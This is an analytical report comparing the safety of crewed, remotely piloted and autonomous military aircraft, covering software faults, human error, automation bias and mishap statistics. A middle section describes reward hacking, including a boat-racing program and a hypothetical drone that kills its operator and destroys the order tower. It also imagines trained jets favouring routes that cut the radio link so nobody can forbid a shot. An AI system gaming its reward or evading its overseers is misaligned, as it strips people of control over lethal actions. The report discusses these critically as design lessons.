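Some software faults, such as the one on Qantas 72, lie in how the program handles a failing sensor. *Avis* (2021) separates these from ordinary logic errors among 215 bugs reported in the same two autopilots between 2016 and 2019. The worst of the 215 ended in a crash or a drone flying away. *RouthSearch* (2025) looked for tuning values that expose mistakes in the logic. With badly chosen values, a drone ordered to brake circled endlessly because the program commanded zero speed, which the unstable drone could never reach. The wrong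 numbers for the YFQ-42A's weight may have played a similar role, if the rest of its control law was sound.

Language models can now do much of this searching. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model reads the code and proposes flaws, another writes tests for a flight simulator, and a third checks the flight logs. The system proposed 428 flaws. The researchers set aside 235 that the simulator could not test, such as those involving camera mounts. The system rejected 46 of the rest, and two experts rejected another 40. Merging duplicates left 105 previously unknown flaws.

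| Kind of flaw | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Badly handled command inputs | 57 | The software accepts a negative radius for a circular boundary |
| Parts of the program that disagree | 29 | A drone switches to "hold" when told to pause, but flies on |
| Departures from the command standard | 11 | A setting for leaving a circling pattern also demands a particular heading |
| Safeguards that do not apply | 8 | Some commands skip the boundary check, so the drone can enter restricted airspace |

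None of these flaws makes the program crash, so common testing tools would miss them. In one, an operator adds a no-fly zone across a route the software has already approved. PX4 accepts the new zone but does not reliably check the old route against it, and the drone flies into the zone. A person watching a map could see this and send another command. The drone that keeps flying in "hold" is more misleading, because its status shows that it has obeyed.

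The result depends heavily on how the code is prepared. When Liang and colleagues gave four models whole source files containing a known flaw, none found it. When the researchers first extracted the relevant lines, the strongest model found it in all three attempts. The flaws come from simulated flights of small-drone software, so their number does not predict how many flaws a combat jet's software has. But a manufacturer could use the same method on its own code, and so could an enemy who obtained the code.

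### Correct code with the wrong goal

Software can do something its designers did not want for two reasons. In a coding error, the program departs from its specification, the description of what it should do. In the other case, the program follows its specification, but the specification contains a wrong goal or rule. MCAS lowered the nose when its sensor reported a high angle, much as its designers had specified. The F-35 at Eielson was in flight but used the correct rules for an aircraft on the ground. Checking the code against its specification would not have caught either problem.

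Trained software makes wrong goals easier to create, because engineers specify a reward and let the program find how to earn it. Suppose they give a patrolling jet one point for every intruder it drives out of an area, and five aircraft approach. The jet would earn five points by letting them all in and then chasing them out, but nothing by turning them away at the boundary, so training will favour letting them in. Taking off three points for each entry would remove that incentive, but the software might then learn to attack anything that comes near.

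Programs do learn such tricks. In 2016 OpenAI trained one to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The program circled in a lagoon without finishing the race, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and scored higher than human players usually did.

The most famous military example is an imagined one, which Col. Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described at a London conference in 2023. In his story, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator forbade an attack, the drone killed the operator. After it was penalized for that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. Many people thought Hamilton was describing a real simulation, but the Air Force denied having run one, and a spokeswoman called it "a hypothetical thought experiment" (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*).

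The story is still a fair illustration of a badly chosen reward, but it is poor evidence about what a combat jet would do. A program can learn to attack its operator in training only if the simulator includes the operator as a possible target and the program tries the attack. It is easier to imagine a less dramatic failure, in which training favours routes behind hills that block the radio link, because simulated jets score more hits when nobody can forbid a shot. This could happen without the software representing an operator at all, and each flight would look like an ordinary lost link.

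A pilot usually knows what an order is for, and would see that letting intruders in defeats the purpose of a patrol. If a faulty program made an autonomous jet let some intruders in, requiring a person to approve each shot would not reveal the fault, because every target submitted for approval would be a real intruder. Someone would have to review the whole patrol and ask why so many were getting through.

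## How do human crews and supervisors fail?

A person who can override faulty software can also make mistakes. Human error played a part in 70 to 80 per cent of civil and military aviation accidents, according to *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000). That figure is more than 25 years old, and it doesn't mean that removing the pilot would prevent that share of accidents, because people also write an uncrewed aircraft's code, service its engine and plan its route.

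### Tracing an error back from the cockpit

Shappell and Wiegmann designed their classification system, HFACS, because most accident databases were not based on a theory of human error. It builds on the psychologist James Reason's comparison of an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when the holes line up. Investigators begin with the unsafe act and work back through three further levels. Shappell and Wiegmann (2002) classify failing to scan the instruments, for example, as an unsafe act, and poor teamwork as a condition that makes such an act more likely.

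A crash near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 shows how the levels connect. US Customs and Border Protection was flying a remotely piloted Predator B, a civilian version of the Reaper, when the pilot's console froze. The pilot moved control to the next console, where a colleague had been operating the camera. One lever on that console adjusts the camera when the console is set to run the sensors, but controls the fuel when it is set to fly the aircraft. The lever was in the position that shuts off the fuel, so the engine stopped and the aircraft glided into the ground.

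| HFACS level | What it covers | The Nogales crash |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and rule-breaking by the people at the controls | The pilot switched consoles without following the checklist, which would have matched the levers |
| Preconditions | Fatigue, poor teamwork, confusing equipment | One lever had two unrelated functions |
| Unsafe supervision | Missing oversight, badly planned flights | The instructor who should have been present was in another building |
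| Organisational influences | Money, procedures, priorities | The agency kept flying although its consoles had frozen before |

"Pilot error" accurately describes the top row, but replacing the pilot would not have changed the other three. Earlier causes are also hard to judge, because investigators already know the outcome and can find some shortage in almost any organisation.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was coming in to land on an aircraft carrier. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the US Navy's command investigation found a similar chain of causes behind the mistake, with a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

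Classifying an accident also takes judgement. In March 2026 a KC-135 tanker crashed in Iraq, killing all six people aboard. According to The American Legion's (2026) summary of a report in The Atlantic, early intelligence indicated that the pilots were evading anti-aircraft fire, which US Central Command disputed. According to the same report, investigators would probably call the crash an "avoidable mishap" in congested airspace. Whether the deaths count as combat losses or as the result of human error depends on which account is right.

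### When the body misleads the pilot

Pilots can lose track of which way is up, a failure called spatial disorientation. The inner ear detects changes in rotation, so in a long, steady turn the sense of turning fades after about 10 to 20 seconds. Leveling the wings then feels like a turn the other way, and the pilot's natural response is to roll back into the original turn.

The inner ear also cannot distinguish forward acceleration from a backward tilt. If an aircraft accelerates at *a* and gravity is *g*, a pilot who can't see the horizon feels tilted back by an angle θ, where

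tan θ = a/g

At an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the angle of the false climb, θ, is about 22 degrees. A pilot who pushes the nose down to correct for it may fly into the ground. The remedy is to trust the instruments, which is hard when they contradict what the pilot feels.

A US Air Force review counted 72 severe mishaps from spatial disorientation between 1993 and 2013, which killed 101 people and destroyed 65 aircraft. Pilots still become disoriented in newer aircraft. In April 2019, a Japanese F-35A on a night training flight fell from about 4,700 metres to below 300 in roughly 15 seconds and hit the Pacific. The pilot had spoken calmly on the radio shortly before and apparently never tried to eject. Japan's defence ministry concluded that he had probably become disoriented without realising it.

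Hard turns can also make a pilot faint. The heart has to push blood up to the brain, roughly 30 centimetres above it, and the pressure this costs is

Δp = ρ·n·g·h

where ρ is the density of blood, h the height and n the load in multiples of gravity. It comes to about 23 millimetres of mercury for each g. The heart supplies an average of about 100, so a relaxed person's brain runs short of blood at a little over 4 g. Fighter pilots tense their muscles and wear trousers that squeeze their legs, which lets them work at up to 9 g for short periods. A pilot who gets the timing wrong can lose consciousness within seconds, often without warning, and then needs about 12 seconds to come round and as long again to think clearly. An autonomous jet has no such limit, although its wings and engine still do.

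### Software that pulls up

A pilot who becomes disoriented, faints or gets distracted can crash a working aircraft into the ground. According to Air Force figures from around the time it introduced a remedy, such crashes accounted for 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

The remedy was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in 2014. It continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery, in which the jet rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g, and uses the jet's position and a stored terrain map to check that the path clears the ground. The software takes the controls only when the predicted path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground. It then flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

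If speed stays constant, the height lost in the pull-up is roughly

H = v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

where v is the speed, γ the angle of the dive and n the load. At 250 metres a second in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up needs about 470 metres. Each second spent rolling upright first costs nearly 180 more. Speed enters as a square, so a jet that dives at 300 metres a second needs about 670 metres for the pull-up alone.

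In 2016 a trainee over Arizona fainted in a turn at more than 8 g. His F-16 rolled into a dive of about 55 degrees and passed 1,200 kilometres an hour. His instructor, in another jet, recognised the problem but could only shout at him to recover. The F-16's collision-avoidance software, Auto GCAS, needed only to detect that the jet was about to crash. It pulled the jet out of the dive when it was less than ten seconds from the ground, and the trainee came round and flew home.

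Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, has credited it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would not have pulled up in time, which is easier to accept for an unconscious trainee than for a pilot who was merely late. Even so, the record is direct evidence that software can correct human error in ordinary service, not just in a simulator. The Japanese F-35A crashed before that type had Auto GCAS.

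Preventing crashes into the ground is a task unusually well suited to software, because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground. Engineers designed Auto GCAS to act at the last moment, since pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. It cannot help a jet that is too slow to pull up, and it does not check for other aircraft. It also needs an accurate position, so false satellite signals could mislead it as they do an airliner's terrain warning system.

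### Tired and overloaded

After about 17 hours awake, people in laboratory tests perform roughly as badly as they do with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, the drink-driving limit in many countries. Tired people are also poor judges of how tired they are. Overload also impairs performance, because attention narrows to whatever seems most urgent. A pilot concentrating on a radar display may not hear a radio call.

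Fatigue and overload usually combine with other causes. In May 2020 an F-35A landed at Eglin Air Force Base at night about 50 knots too fast, with its automatic speed hold still on. The jet bounced, its control software and the pilot's stick movements worked against each other, and the pilot ejected. Investigators mentioned fatigue, a misaligned helmet display that distracted the pilot, over-reliance on the speed hold, and training that did not explain how the control software would behave. An uncrewed jet would have avoided the pilot fatigue and the helmet problem, but it would still have had the control software.

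### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The largest recent loss of crewed American fighters to mistaken identity happened on 2 March 2026 (local time), when three F-15Es went down over Kuwait. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived.

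"Air defences" could mean a missile battery or a fighter. The next day, people familiar with the episode said surface-to-air fire was no longer the leading theory and they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Three unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that one jet had fired three missiles. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed the claim but could not confirm it. Investigators were also checking whether ground systems had played a part, according to Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026).

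The physical evidence is consistent with a fighter having shot down the jets. Video shows one F-15E spinning down with its engines on fire and both vertical tails gone, and everyone survived. A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this suggested shots from behind with a heat-seeking missile that carries a fairly small warhead. But the footage shows only one of the three jets, and TWZ did not rule out a missile fired from the ground.

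Later articles stated the claim more firmly than the public evidence supports. In May, Air Force Times reported as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, though the Congressional Research Service report it was covering names no shooter. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) also blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, citing unnamed sources. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still says only "friendly fire". Neither government appears to have published an investigation, and Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) noted in September that the cause of the misidentification remained partly unexplained. The evidence establishes that Kuwaiti forces shot down the jets by mistake, probably with an F/A-18. It is unknown what the pilot saw or what controllers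 on the ground said.

The normal procedure should have prevented the mistake. A military aircraft carries a transponder that replies to a coded radio signal if it has the right code. The former pilot explained that a fighter on air defence sends this signal first, and if it gets no friendly reply, the pilot flies closer to look. An aircraft that doesn't reply but is only flying along has not shown hostile intent. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' transponders were on.

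A jet's silence is weak evidence that it is hostile, because friendly aircraft are so common. Suppose there are 50 friendly jets in the area for every hostile one, and 2 per cent of the friendly ones fail to answer because of a fault or a wrong code. There will be one silent friend for every silent enemy, so a pilot who fires at a silent jet has an even chance of killing an ally. A pilot who expects an attack can easily disregard these odds. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, and an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

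Visual identification can also fail. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq got no proper reply to their electronic identification query from two helicopters, flew past them and identified them as Iraqi. The pilots shot down both helicopters, which were American Black Hawks, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of a radar aircraft had tracked the helicopters earlier but did not intervene. The pilots had expected no friendly helicopters there, which probably made them more likely to mistake these for hostile ones.

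An autonomous jet would also encounter aircraft whose transponders don't respond. Its designers could make it wait longer before firing, because nobody on board would die if it waited too long, but waiting would also let a real enemy shoot first.

### People who watch machines

People who supervise automated systems tend to accept the system's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students watched gauges during a simple simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that alerted them to most events but missed a few. Those students caught 59 per cent of the events that the aid missed, while students with no aid caught 97 per cent. Military operators might check more carefully than the students did, but the students faced no enemy and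 had few other tasks.

Attention also fades. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that occasionally made a double jump. Within half an hour, they were missing more of the jumps. A supervisor of a patrolling jet does similar work, spending hours watching for something that rarely happens.

Approving nearly every shot the software recommends can look sensible. Suppose it recommends 1,000 shots, 10 of them wrong. A cautious supervisor blocks 5 of the wrong ones, but also about 20 of the right ones (2 per cent). Unless someone reviews the blocked shots afterwards, the commander will see the 20 missed targets but not the 5 wrong shots the supervisor stopped, and the supervisor will come under pressure to approve more.

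On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile homing in on its radar, and the soldiers had very little time to decide whether to fire. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, inquiries found that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it, and that the battery's crew apparently lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shot.

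Ten days later, a Patriot killed a US Navy F/A-18 pilot. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre, officers ordered the launchers made ready but didn't order them to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once its launchers were ready.

In both cases a human crew was supervising and could, in principle, have stopped the launch. A Pentagon review panel later criticised how heavily the Patriot's operation relied on automation and how much its operators had learned to trust it. The Patriot is a ground weapon with rule-based software from an earlier generation, so its error rate can't be used to estimate a CCA's. But a CCA's supervisors are in a similar position to the Patriot crews, who had to judge a target from symbols drawn by the Patriot's own software, in less time than it would take to find another source.

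Supervisors also need time to understand the situation when they take over. In one driving simulator study, people who took over from an automated car needed up to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 10 kilometres in that time. Pilots train far more than drivers do, but a supervisor who takes over a jet during a fight has more to learn than a driver does, including which aircraft are hostile, what task the jet was carrying out and how many missiles remain.

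### One pilot and several jets

A pilot who directs CCAs is also flying a fighter. Researchers use a simple formula for how many machines one person can supervise:

N = T/I + 1

The number of uncrewed jets a pilot can supervise depends on how long each jet can work acceptably without attention and how long the pilot needs to deal with it. If each jet can manage alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one pilot can handle five, because the pilot can attend to the other four while the first works alone. If an attack cuts the time alone to 20 seconds and raises the attention needed to 20 seconds, the pilot can handle only two. The pilot's own aircraft also takes some of that attention.

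The formula also assumes that only one jet needs a decision at a time. If four jets need decisions at once and each decision takes 20 seconds, the last jet waits a minute before the pilot looks at it. An enemy could deliberately cause this delay without any hacking, by approaching from several directions.

Better autonomy raises the number of aircraft one person can supervise. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found in 2007 that naval personnel could redirect up to 12 simulated cruise missiles in flight, but did worse with 16. The missiles flew themselves and needed a person only when their targets changed, which is closer to a CCA than to a Reaper. However, the participants sat at a console and were not under fire. The F-22 pilot who gave orders to a CCA in October directed only one jet, so that flight doesn't show how well a pilot can direct several.

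An aircraft that needs less attention from its pilot can make automation bias worse, because the pilot knows less about what the aircraft has been doing. Designers then have to choose which decisions justify interrupting the pilot.

### Doubt, improvisation and refusal

Supporters of crewed aircraft often argue that a person under attack will sense that something is wrong, work around it, or refuse an order that makes no sense. Some evidence supports each claim.

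Improvisation is the advantage of human crews with the strongest evidence. In November 2003 a missile hit an Airbus A300 cargo aircraft just after it left Baghdad and destroyed all its hydraulic systems, so the three crew could not move the control surfaces. No procedure had prepared them for this, but within minutes they learned to steer by changing the thrust of the two engines, and they landed. Software had already steered this way in 1995, when NASA landed an MD-11 airliner using a program that controlled only the engines. That program worked because engineers had anticipated the problem, and no one had installed it in the A300.

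In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report and judged it a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve many more. He was right, but much of what the public knows about his reasoning comes from his later interviews, in which he admitted he had been far from certain.

Crews can also notice a warning sign and explain it away. In March 2003, two American A-10 pilots in Iraq noticed orange panels on a group of vehicles, the agreed sign for friendly forces. A controller had told them there were no friendly troops in the area, so they decided the panels were rockets. They attacked and killed a British soldier.

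Human crews can refuse to go along with what their own side is doing. In March 1968 the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers at My Lai, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked the people he was trying to rescue. The Army later decorated Thompson and his two crewmen. Software of the kind described here would have intervened only if somebody had written the rule in advance. But a crew's independence can also cause harm. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan mistook a training exercise for an attack from the ground and asked permission to fire. A controller told him to hold fire, but he declared self-defence and dropped a bomb that killed four Canadian soldiers.

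None of these people faced a forged order or a hacked display, so the claim that a pilot would see through one remains unproven. A pilot would plausibly see through a plainly absurd order, such as one to bomb the pilot's own base. But a competent attacker would send something believable, such as slightly wrong coordinates, and pilots have attacked wrong coordinates before without noticing.

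## Which kind of aircraft is lost more often?

The US Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft have more serious accidents per flight hour than its crewed aircraft. In fiscal 2023 the rates were 2.91 and 1.18 per 100,000 hours, respectively, according to Air Force Times' *air forces costliest accidents maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). Autonomous combat jets have not flown enough to have a meaningful rate. The gap between remotely piloted and crewed aircraft looks wider in combat. The United States has lost at least 45 Reapers in operations against Iran since February 2026, while Iran has shot down one F-15E.

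Both comparisons depend on what people count and what they divide it by.

### Calculating a mishap rate

A mishap rate is the number of accidents for every 100,000 hours flown:

R = 100,000 × N / H

where N is the number of mishaps and H the number of flight hours. The US military currently puts a mishap in Class A if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million.

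The Air Force Safety Center reported 17 Class A mishaps for fiscal 2009, a rate of 0.80 per 100,000 flight hours, and eight destroyed aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That rate implies about 2.1 million flight hours (100,000 × 17 / 0.80), or about 0.38 aircraft destroyed per 100,000 hours.

Rates based on a few accidents are imprecise. In fiscal 2011 the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft had 13 Class A mishaps, or 3.8 per 100,000 flight hours, which implies about 342,000 hours flown. Over that many hours, an underlying rate anywhere from about 2.0 to 6.5 could have produced 13 mishaps by chance.

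### Rates by aircraft type

The figures below for individual types are Air Force data from the early 2010s, apart from the Predator's first years.

| Aircraft | Period | Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-1 Predator | First dozen years of service | 13.7 |
| MQ-1 Predator | 2009 to 2014 | 4.79 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | 2009 to 2014 | 3.17 |
| RQ-4 Global Hawk | Start of service to 2012 | About 15 |
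| F-16 | 2009 to 2014 | 1.96 |
| F-15 | 2009 to 2014 | 1.47 |

The Global Hawk fleet was small, so a few crashes were enough to produce its high rate. The Predator's improvement was measured over much more flying. Its annual flight hours rose from about 79,000 in fiscal 2007 to 239,000 in fiscal 2011.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, an Air Force Safety Center engineer credited the improvement to better design, while Air Force Times' *number of air force drone related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) attributes it to operators' growing experience and more flying. All of these probably helped, but published rates can't show how much each contributed.

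Crewed fighters also had poor records when they were new, so any comparison has to account for how long each type has been in service. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, object to comparing an aircraft that has flown about 140,000 hours with one that has flown more than 4 million. They instead compared the Reaper's early record with those of crewed aircraft at the same stage. When the Predator's rate stood at 6.6, an Air Force officer whose unit flew Predators told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was falling faster than the F-16's had when that jet entered service.

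He also argued, less convincingly, that it was "unfair" to see the Predator's rate as high, because a very small fleet was flying about ten times as many hours as a typical F-16 wing. The extra flying explains why the public kept hearing about crashed Predators, but a rate per flight hour already accounts for the number of hours flown.

Mishap rates can also rise in a mature force. The Pentagon-wide rate of Class A mishaps generally increased from 2020 to 2024, and a task force began examining the causes in 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*.

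### A moving threshold

In fiscal 2009, damage had to cost at least $1 million to count as a Class A mishap. The threshold was $2 million by fiscal 2015 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *aviation mishaps increase after record safe year*) and is now $2.5 million. A mishap with $1.5 million in damage would therefore have raised the Class A rate in 2009 but not in 2015, so the rate could fall even if flying became no safer.

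A fixed Class A threshold is also easier to reach with an expensive aircraft than with a cheaper one. A Predator cost about $5 million, so damage had to equal two-fifths of its price to reach the 2015 threshold. MyBaseGuide's *military aircraft accidents* puts the loss of the F-35A that crashed in Alaska in January 2025 at $196.5 million. Damage worth little more than 1 per cent of that sum would reach today's threshold. Expensive fighters can therefore have many Class A mishaps that leave them repairable.

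Counting only destroyed aircraft avoids this problem. The rates below are approximate. *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) reports that nearly 4.6 Reapers were destroyed each year, and the Reaper's rate divides that figure by an assumed 300,000 flight hours a year. The F-35's rate is based on about a dozen losses in the worldwide fleet's first million flight hours.

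| Aircraft | Period | Destroyed per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | Fiscal 2015 to 2021 | About 1.5 |
| F-16, US Air Force | Whole service life | About 3 |
| F-15, US Air Force | Whole service life | About 2 |
| F-35, all versions and countries | Start of service to early 2025 | About 1.2 |

By this measure the Reaper is not obviously worse than a fighter, though the lifetime figures for the F-16 and F-15 include their dangerous early decades. The comparison also stops in 2021, the last year covered by the Air Force's public data on Reaper mishaps.

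Dividing by flights instead of hours changes the result again. If a Reaper flight lasts 20 hours and an F-16 flight an hour and a half, then at their 2009 to 2014 rates the Reaper would have a Class A mishap about once in 1,600 flights, and the F-16 once in 34,000. Hourly rates make an aircraft that spends most of its hours cruising look safer, because take-off and landing are disproportionately dangerous. The YFQ-42A's one loss in about 43 flights is far worse than either figure, but it comes from a new prototype.

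### People, machinery, software and links

The Air Force's published cause groups do not separate software from other failures. U.S. Air Force (2003) divided Class A mishaps into operations, logistics and maintenance, and miscellaneous. The logistics group includes design faults, so a programming error would probably be counted there, along with a badly repaired engine. The miscellaneous group includes bird strikes, weather and cases with too little information to assign a cause. Lost links had no separate group.

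A 2003 Pentagon reliability study attributed 37 per cent of failures in the remotely piloted aircraft of the time to engines and power, 26 per cent to flight control, 17 per cent to people, 11 per cent to communications and 9 per cent to other causes. The flight-control share covered mechanical parts as well as computers, so these figures don't isolate software. The aircraft were also much simpler than a CCA.

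In 2006, researchers who examined 221 American military drone mishaps found that operators' errors contributed to about 60 per cent. The Pentagon's figure of 17 per cent is probably so much lower because it covers only mishaps in which human error was the main cause. The figure of 70 to 80 per cent for human error in aviation generally also counts contributing causes, so comparing it with the Pentagon's would make removing the pilot look far more effective than it is.

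Many accidents belong in several groups. An analyst who had to pick one cause for the Alaskan F-35A crash could reasonably choose maintenance (the water in the hydraulic fluid), software (the switch to taxiing rules) or human judgement (the second touch on the runway).

The Reaper lost over the Mediterranean crashed because a part that held its propeller, which had a history of excessive wear, wore out, possibly before its scheduled replacement at about 1,500 flight hours. A Reaper has one engine and one propeller, so neither a pilot on board nor better tactical software would have kept it flying for long.

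### Eighty-one aircraft in the Iran war

The best public list of American aircraft losses against Iran comes from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Its edition of 5 October 2026 lists 81 aircraft lost or damaged since 28 February, and the individual entries add up to that total. The researchers used news reports and official statements, without access to classified damage assessments.

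"Lost or damaged" covers very different events, so the table divides the 81 aircraft by what happened to them. It is based on the list and the fuller accounts from Military Times' *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (2026) and Air Force Times.

| What happened | Crewed | Remotely piloted |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fire in flight | 5 (3 destroyed, 2 damaged) | 3 |
| Friendly fire | 3 | None known |
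| Accident | 3 (2 destroyed, 1 landed) | 1 |
| Iranian strike on a base | 15 | None listed |
| Destroyed by US forces on the ground | 6 | None listed |
| Cause not given | None | 45 |
| Total | 32 | 49 |

Some entries involve judgement. The table counts an Apache helicopter shot down over the Strait of Hormuz as lost to enemy fire, although the list does not identify who shot it down. It also counts the disputed tanker crash in Iraq as an accident. The friendly-fire losses are the three F-15Es over Kuwait.

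Damage on the ground accounts for nearly half of the crewed total. A strike on a base in Jordan lightly damaged eight F-15s, which returned to service. The list also counts an E-3 radar aircraft as damaged, although several outlets reported it destroyed. Excluding the E-3, 14 crewed aircraft were destroyed, six of them blown up by American troops during a rescue.

The figure of 45 Reapers comes from an August article that cited three US officials. Other reports make it plausible. The Congressional Research Service had counted 24 by May, and a Pentagon report gave 30 by the end of June, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Iran bắn nổ UAV 30 triệu USD của Mỹ ở Hormuz*. The two counts are not fully independent, because the Pentagon report took some of its aircraft numbers from earlier editions of the congressional list, according to Scripps News' *US has lost or sustained damage to 81 aircraft*.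 By late November, Iran was claiming about 58, according to ABNA's *Informe* (2026), an Iranian report that has not been independently confirmed.

The congressional list gives no cause for any of the 45 losses. TechRadar's *Forty-five Reapers lost as Iran's defenses expose a costly weakness* attributes the losses to Iranian air defences, and the peacetime accident rate supports that explanation for at least many of them. At that rate, 3.17 accidents per 100,000 hours, Reapers would need to fly about 1.4 million hours to have 45 accidents. The United States had about 185 Reapers before the war. Even if all of them had flown day and night from 28 February to mid-August, they would have logged only about 740,000 hours. Accidents at the peacetime rate could therefore explain only a minority of the losses, and probably a small one.

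### Why the counts don't give a risk per mission

The forty-five Reapers lost were about a quarter of the pre-war Reaper fleet, while the four F-15Es destroyed were about 2 per cent of the F-15E fleet. Calculating the risk per mission would also require the number of sorties each type flew over or near Iran, which the military has not published.

Suppose Reapers flew 9,000 sorties and F-15Es flew 800. Both types would then have lost one aircraft in every 200 sorties. If each Reaper sortie lasted 20 hours and each F-15E sortie lasted five, the Reaper's loss rate per hour would be a quarter of the F-15E's. These sortie numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the loss count, as are others that could make the Reaper look ten times worse.

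Commanders also send the two types on different missions. Air Force Times' *5 times in history enemies shot down a US drone* (2019) notes that drones take missions too risky for a crew. A Reaper may circle for hours within reach of a missile battery, while an F-15E releases its weapons and leaves. If commanders use uncrewed aircraft sensibly, those aircraft will have a higher loss rate than crewed ones, even if both types would be equally safe on the same mission.

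The aircraft also differ in design. The Reaper is a slow propeller aircraft designed to hunt militants who had few air defences. An F-15E can outrun some threats, and it has two engines and a crew who can watch for missiles. A pilot aboard a Reaper could also watch for missiles but would not make the aircraft faster. The speed and spare systems of crewed fighters may explain much of the difference in losses that people attribute to pilots.

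Official secrecy makes these effects harder to separate. A US official confirmed the loss of seven Reapers near Yemen within about six weeks in 2025 but gave no cause, according to The Jordan Times' *US lost seven multi-million-dollar drones in Yemen area since March* (2025). In 2020, the Air Force's safety chief declined to discuss some safety measures, citing the need for confidentiality, according to Air Force Times' *fighter accidents rose in 2019 despite overall decline in mishap rates* (2020). Iran and its allies also have reasons to claim they shot down a drone that in fact broke down.

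Peacetime mishap rates usually exclude combat losses, so they do not fill the gap. Accidents during combat operations can be left out too. In April 2025 an F/A-18 being towed inside the carrier USS Harry S. Truman fell into the sea. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*, the Navy did not report it as a safety mishap under its guidelines because the ship was on combat operations.

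### Lives and aircraft

At least seven people died in crewed aircraft lost in the Iran war, six in the tanker crash and a Navy squadron commander in a helicopter that came down in the Arabian Sea. The military did not attribute either loss to enemy fire. All nine people aboard the four F-15Es and the A-10 that were shot down survived.

Rescuing the crew of the F-15E that Iran shot down led to the loss of seven more aircraft and endangered many more people than the two who had been on board. Rescuers had to recover them separately. Enemy fire hit an A-10 supporting the rescuers, and its pilot got it out of Iran before it crashed. Two transport aircraft that had carried commandos into the country could not take off again, so American troops destroyed both, along with four small helicopters.

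A commander may reasonably accept losses in an uncrewed fleet that would be intolerable in a crewed one. The 45 lost Reapers cost roughly $30 million each, or $1.35 billion in all, but nobody was on board to be killed or captured, or to need rescue. In May, when 24 had already been lost, Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Congress that the Reaper was perhaps the campaign's "most valuable player".

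The number of crew deaths expected per 100,000 flight hours is

D = L × n × q

where L is the number of aircraft lost per 100,000 hours, n the number of people on board and q each person's chance of dying when the aircraft is lost. If a single-seat fighter has two losses per 100,000 hours and its pilot dies in one loss out of four, D is 0.5. For an uncrewed aircraft n is zero, so no crew would die even if L were 20.

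Drone losses can still harm people other than aircrew. A drone can hit a house or another aircraft, and soldiers may die if the aircraft protecting them crashes. Commanders may also attempt missions they would otherwise refuse when losing an aircraft matters less, and some of those missions endanger civilians. But drones do save aircrew lives, and mishap rates don't show this because a wrecked drone and a crash that kills six people each count as one Class A mishap.

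### What Reapers can reveal about autonomous jets

Some of the Reaper's history probably applies to CCA. A new design is likely to have more accidents in its first years than later, whether its pilot is on board, on the ground or replaced by software. Engines will still wear out, and maintenance staff will still make mistakes. Designers who expect to lose some aircraft may leave out backup systems to save money, which makes a single broken part more dangerous. CCA also have the full benefit of carrying no crew who might need rescue.

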